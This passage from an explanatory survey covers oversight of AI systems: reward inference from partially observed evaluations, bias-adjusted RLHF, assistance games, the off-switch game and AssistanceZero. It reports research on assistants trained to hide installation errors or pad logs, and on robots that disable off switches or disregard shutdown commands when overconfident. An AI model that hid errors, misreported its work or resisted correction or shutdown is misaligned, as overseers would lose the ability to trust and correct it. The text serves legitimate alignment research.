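The belief model also has to be roughly right. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred reward, provided the evidence is complete. But the reward errors grow when the views are too similar. Suppose the designer thinks the front view left the evaluator 75% sure of a grasp, when the true figure was 70%. With the blurry side view as the second view, the inferred value of hovering would be 0.02 instead of 0. If the second view had left the evaluator 65% sure, hardly different from the first,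 the same mistake would make that value 0.33.

Evaluators who knew how the robot usually behaves could also give ratings that are right on average. If the hand has grasped the ball in one ambiguous clip out of ten, they would rate each such clip 0.1. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and training would keep changing the robot's behaviour.

### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues' examples involve an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. In one, the assistant can suppress error messages. When a program doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator may think the assistant never tried to install it, or may suspect the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, ordinary RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors.

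Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces pages the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who assumes nothing happened when the log shows no trace teaches the assistant to produce those pages anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

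"When Your AIs Deceive You" calls hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and producing a needless log "overjustification". It proves that when ordinary RLHF leads to a worse policy because evaluators see only part of what happened, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy.

Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware learner on four versions of the software examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three versions, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth version, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices revealed only the average value of the two cases. The evidence had the same ambiguity in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck. They also describe a case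 in which a reward function fits all the feedback but leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

With real evaluators, designers would have to find out what each person believed, and people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using the internal activity of a large AI model to mimic evaluators' beliefs. It also relaxes the requirement for a precise belief model, but describes the practical proposal as preliminary. Mimicking beliefs is difficult when the AI model understands behaviour that the evaluator doesn't, because the model would then have to reproduce the evaluator's misunderstanding. Lang and colleagues could not test whether a model can do this, because they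 used a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were known from the start.

### Giving suspect answers less weight

Designers who don't know what an evaluator believed may still recognise an answer that looks like a common mistake. In a well-known experiment, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

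Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge how likely it is that an evaluator's chosen answer reflects such a bias. They then set a separate beta, the reliability parameter, for each comparison:

beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, θ is the level of suspicion at which beta falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The judge assesses the chosen answer, not the question, so beta stays high for a statistician who avoids the Linda mistake, even though the question misleads most people.

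This can reverse a biased majority only if the judge clearly separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose three evaluators choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer. The fitted reward favours the correct answer only if beta is more than three times as high for the correct choice as for the biased one. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, estimates of 80% for the biased choice and 20% for the correct one give betas of 0.05 and 0.95, which is more than enough. Estimates of 55% and 45% give 0.38 and 0.62, so the biased answer still wins.

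Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions covering 29 cognitive biases, with simulated evaluators who chose the biased answer at fixed rates. Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. After training, its accuracy was:

| Biased choices for each correct one | Same beta for every comparison | Adjusted beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
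| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With the same beta throughout, the model learned from a three-to-one majority to give the biased answer almost every time. The adjustment prevented this only for biases the judge could recognise. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing.

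The judge tended to pick the wrong answer for certain biases, so Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts. A developer could do the same for familiar mistakes. But a judge this accurate might also improve the data by warning evaluators before they answer, which the experiment could not test because it had no real evaluators.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They defend the method by saying it is limited to situations where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is strong for the Linda question, which has a right answer, but much weaker if the model classifies a family's wish to hide a diagnosis from a dying relative as only a bias against bad news.

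### A game with two players

Both methods treat evaluators as people who supply answers for a system to interpret later. In Russell's assistance games, the person can also act to help the machine learn. Both try to make this average as large as possible:

E[Σ gamma^t × R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Here R is their shared reward, θ stands for the parts of it that only the person knows, s_t is the situation at time t, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and gamma is the discount, as before. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced a basic version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016.

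In an interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell explains how an assistance game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted the inferred reward as its own would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot makes the coffee while the person washes. The person also knows that the robot is watching and can act to teach it. For example, someone who normally grabs the nearest cup might reach past it for their favourite.

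This changes how the robot should interpret the person's actions. Reaching for the far cup is stronger evidence of a preference if the person is demonstrating than if they think nobody is watching. But to interpret demonstrations this way, the robot also has to model how well people teach. Hadfield-Menell points out that people can provide only a limited amount of information about their goals at any time.

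### The off switch

The machine in an assistance game also has to decide when to let the person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who always judged correctly would allow the plan when it was good and stop it when it was bad, so waiting would be worth 6. If the person instead errs at rate e, waiting is worth

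0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is therefore better than acting when e is below 0.4. For every 10 percentage points that help cuts from the person's error rate, the value of waiting rises by 1.

In Carro and colleagues' trial, people who read a debate were wrong about 41% of the time. If they were wrong about the robot's plan as often, waiting would be worth 1.9, and the robot would do slightly better by acting without them. Combining three people's votes by confidence cut the error rate to about 35%, which would make waiting worth 2.5. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, debate cut errors from 37% to 30%, which would raise the value of waiting from 2.3 to 3.0. Helping evaluators could therefore determine whether a robot designed this way waits for their judgement.

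The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the plan is good with probability p and the person misjudges it with probability e, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so waiting is better when e is less than 1 − p. A robot that would otherwise act should therefore wait only if the person is less likely to misjudge the plan than the plan is to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

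Real plans have more than two possible values, and people are more likely to notice a disaster than a minor nuisance. For a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the plan's true value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot benefits from waiting because the person's decision is evidence about the plan. If the switch operated at random, S would be zero and waiting could only reduce the value the robot achieves.

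Later work reached similar conclusions under other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot any beliefs and the human any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from a signal. It never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but when the person's rationality is limited, it might leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

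Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is not enough to solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When the machine thinks it knows enough

As the robot learns what people want, it has less reason to wait for their approval. If it becomes 95% sure that a plan is good, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can about what people want, it no longer gains anything by letting them correct it, although they may still want to.

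Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information could disable its off switch before it has finished learning, consult those sources and then decide. In the example with a 60% chance of success, asking a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, but studying the person's old messages would be worth 5.5 if it let the robot reach the right verdict 95% of the time.

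One reply is that ignoring the person does no harm if the machine's confidence is justified. A person who errs 10% of the time would block more good plans than bad ones if 95% of plans were good. But the person may know facts that the machine doesn't, so even a machine that knows their preferences perfectly can have a reason to wait.

People may also value making the final decision. If acting without permission lowers the value to the person by 3, the robot that is 95% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than 35% of the time, rather than only for those who err less than 5% of the time. But this works only if the robot's reward includes that loss, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed how easily designers can leave it out.

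An overconfident machine is more dangerous. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in the reward functions a machine considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a plan really has a 60% chance of being good, but the machine is 99% sure of it because its designers forgot a possible harm. Someone who errs 10% of the time tells the machine to stop. If it had started from the correct 60%, it would lower its estimate to 14%. Because it started from 99%, it only goes down to 92% and concludes that the person is probably wrong. If it had ruled out the harm completely, no number of stop commands would change its estimate.

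A wider range of candidate reward functions would make this less likely, but the designers would have to include harms they hadn't thought of. Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the program works correctly. People could then stop such a system even if parts of its model of their preferences were wrong.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis, and that building today's systems as solutions to them would not by itself do much to reduce extreme risks. Advanced systems would have to track uncertainty about people's goals in ways he thought were beyond the methods then available.

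### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when the person had a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, applies assistance games to Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Only the person, not the assistant, can see the plan of the house, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

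An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action, and used these predictions to plan ahead. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, which helped a little, but they warned that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from building.

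The assistant needed simulated people for it to help during training, so they recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several ways of imitating them. Simulated players that chose nearly optimal actions were too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Players trained purely to copy people were too slow because their small mistakes accumulated. Players that combined copying with planning matched people's speed and were the best partners for training.

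In the human trial, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with three different assistants, in random order. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5:

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 1.7 |
| Trained in an assistance game | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game model than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed others that were also wrong.

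This shows that the method works with real people on a task with far too many possible goals to list. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a shared building task. The trial tested whether an assistant could infer a goal from people's actions, and the participants could see exactly what they were supposed to build, so it provides little evidence about people who are wrong about what they want or can't tell whether the result is good.

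Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would get no reward for fooling the simulated user if the judge noticed. The judge would become the weak point, as in the debate experiments, and people would still have to check that its verdicts matched their own.

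### Correcting a bias or removing it

Designers have to know where a bias occurs to adjust for it in evaluators' answers. Suppose that when the user is wrong, an answer that corrects them is better than an agreeable one by 1, but evaluators' liking for flattery adds 1.5 to the agreeable answer. With beta = 1, evaluators choose the agreeable answer 62% of the time. Subtracting 1.5 from the agreeable answer's fitted reward restores the correcting answer's advantage of 1. Now suppose the user is right, the agreeable answer is better by 1, and flattery doesn't affect the evaluators' choice. Subtracting 1.5 in this case would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

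Correction takes little extra work once designers have this information. Measuring ten kinds of error takes about 4,000 audit judgements, at about 400 for each kind. Designers could then reinterpret a million existing comparisons without using any more of the evaluators' time. Adding five minutes of help to each of those comparisons would take about 83,000 hours, and would improve the judgements only if the help was effective.

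However, correction can't recover information that evaluators never had. If a hidden error and a clean installation look identical, no reinterpretation of the ratings will separate them. Correction also becomes unreliable when evaluators are wrong nearly half the time. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are good, and each evaluator mistakes good for bad, or bad for good, at the same known rate. Designers can work backwards from the share of answers that evaluators approve, with these results:

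| Evaluators' error rate | Judgements needed, compared with perfect evaluators | Estimated share of good answers if designers assume an error rate 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 times as many | 84% |
| 30% | 9.2 times as many | 90% |
| 40% | 38.5 times as many | 110%, which is impossible |

Help that reduces evaluators' error rate from 40% to 30% cuts the number of judgements needed by about three-quarters and makes a mistake in the error model much less serious. Help can therefore make the correction much more reliable even if evaluators still make many errors.

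Inference can in turn show where help is worth paying for. If a belief-aware learner has inferred the value of grasping but not of hovering, it can request a side view of the clips where the difference matters, and evaluators can judge the rest from the front. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap, partial views with expensive, complete ones in roughly this way. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what it did, though evaluators would need a way to tell whether its answers were true.

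Designers who combine the two methods have to record what help each evaluator received. Suppose a side camera shows an evaluator that the hand is only hovering, so they rate the clip 0. If the belief model still assumes they saw only the front view and believed the hand had grasped the ball, the learner will infer that grasping is worth nothing.
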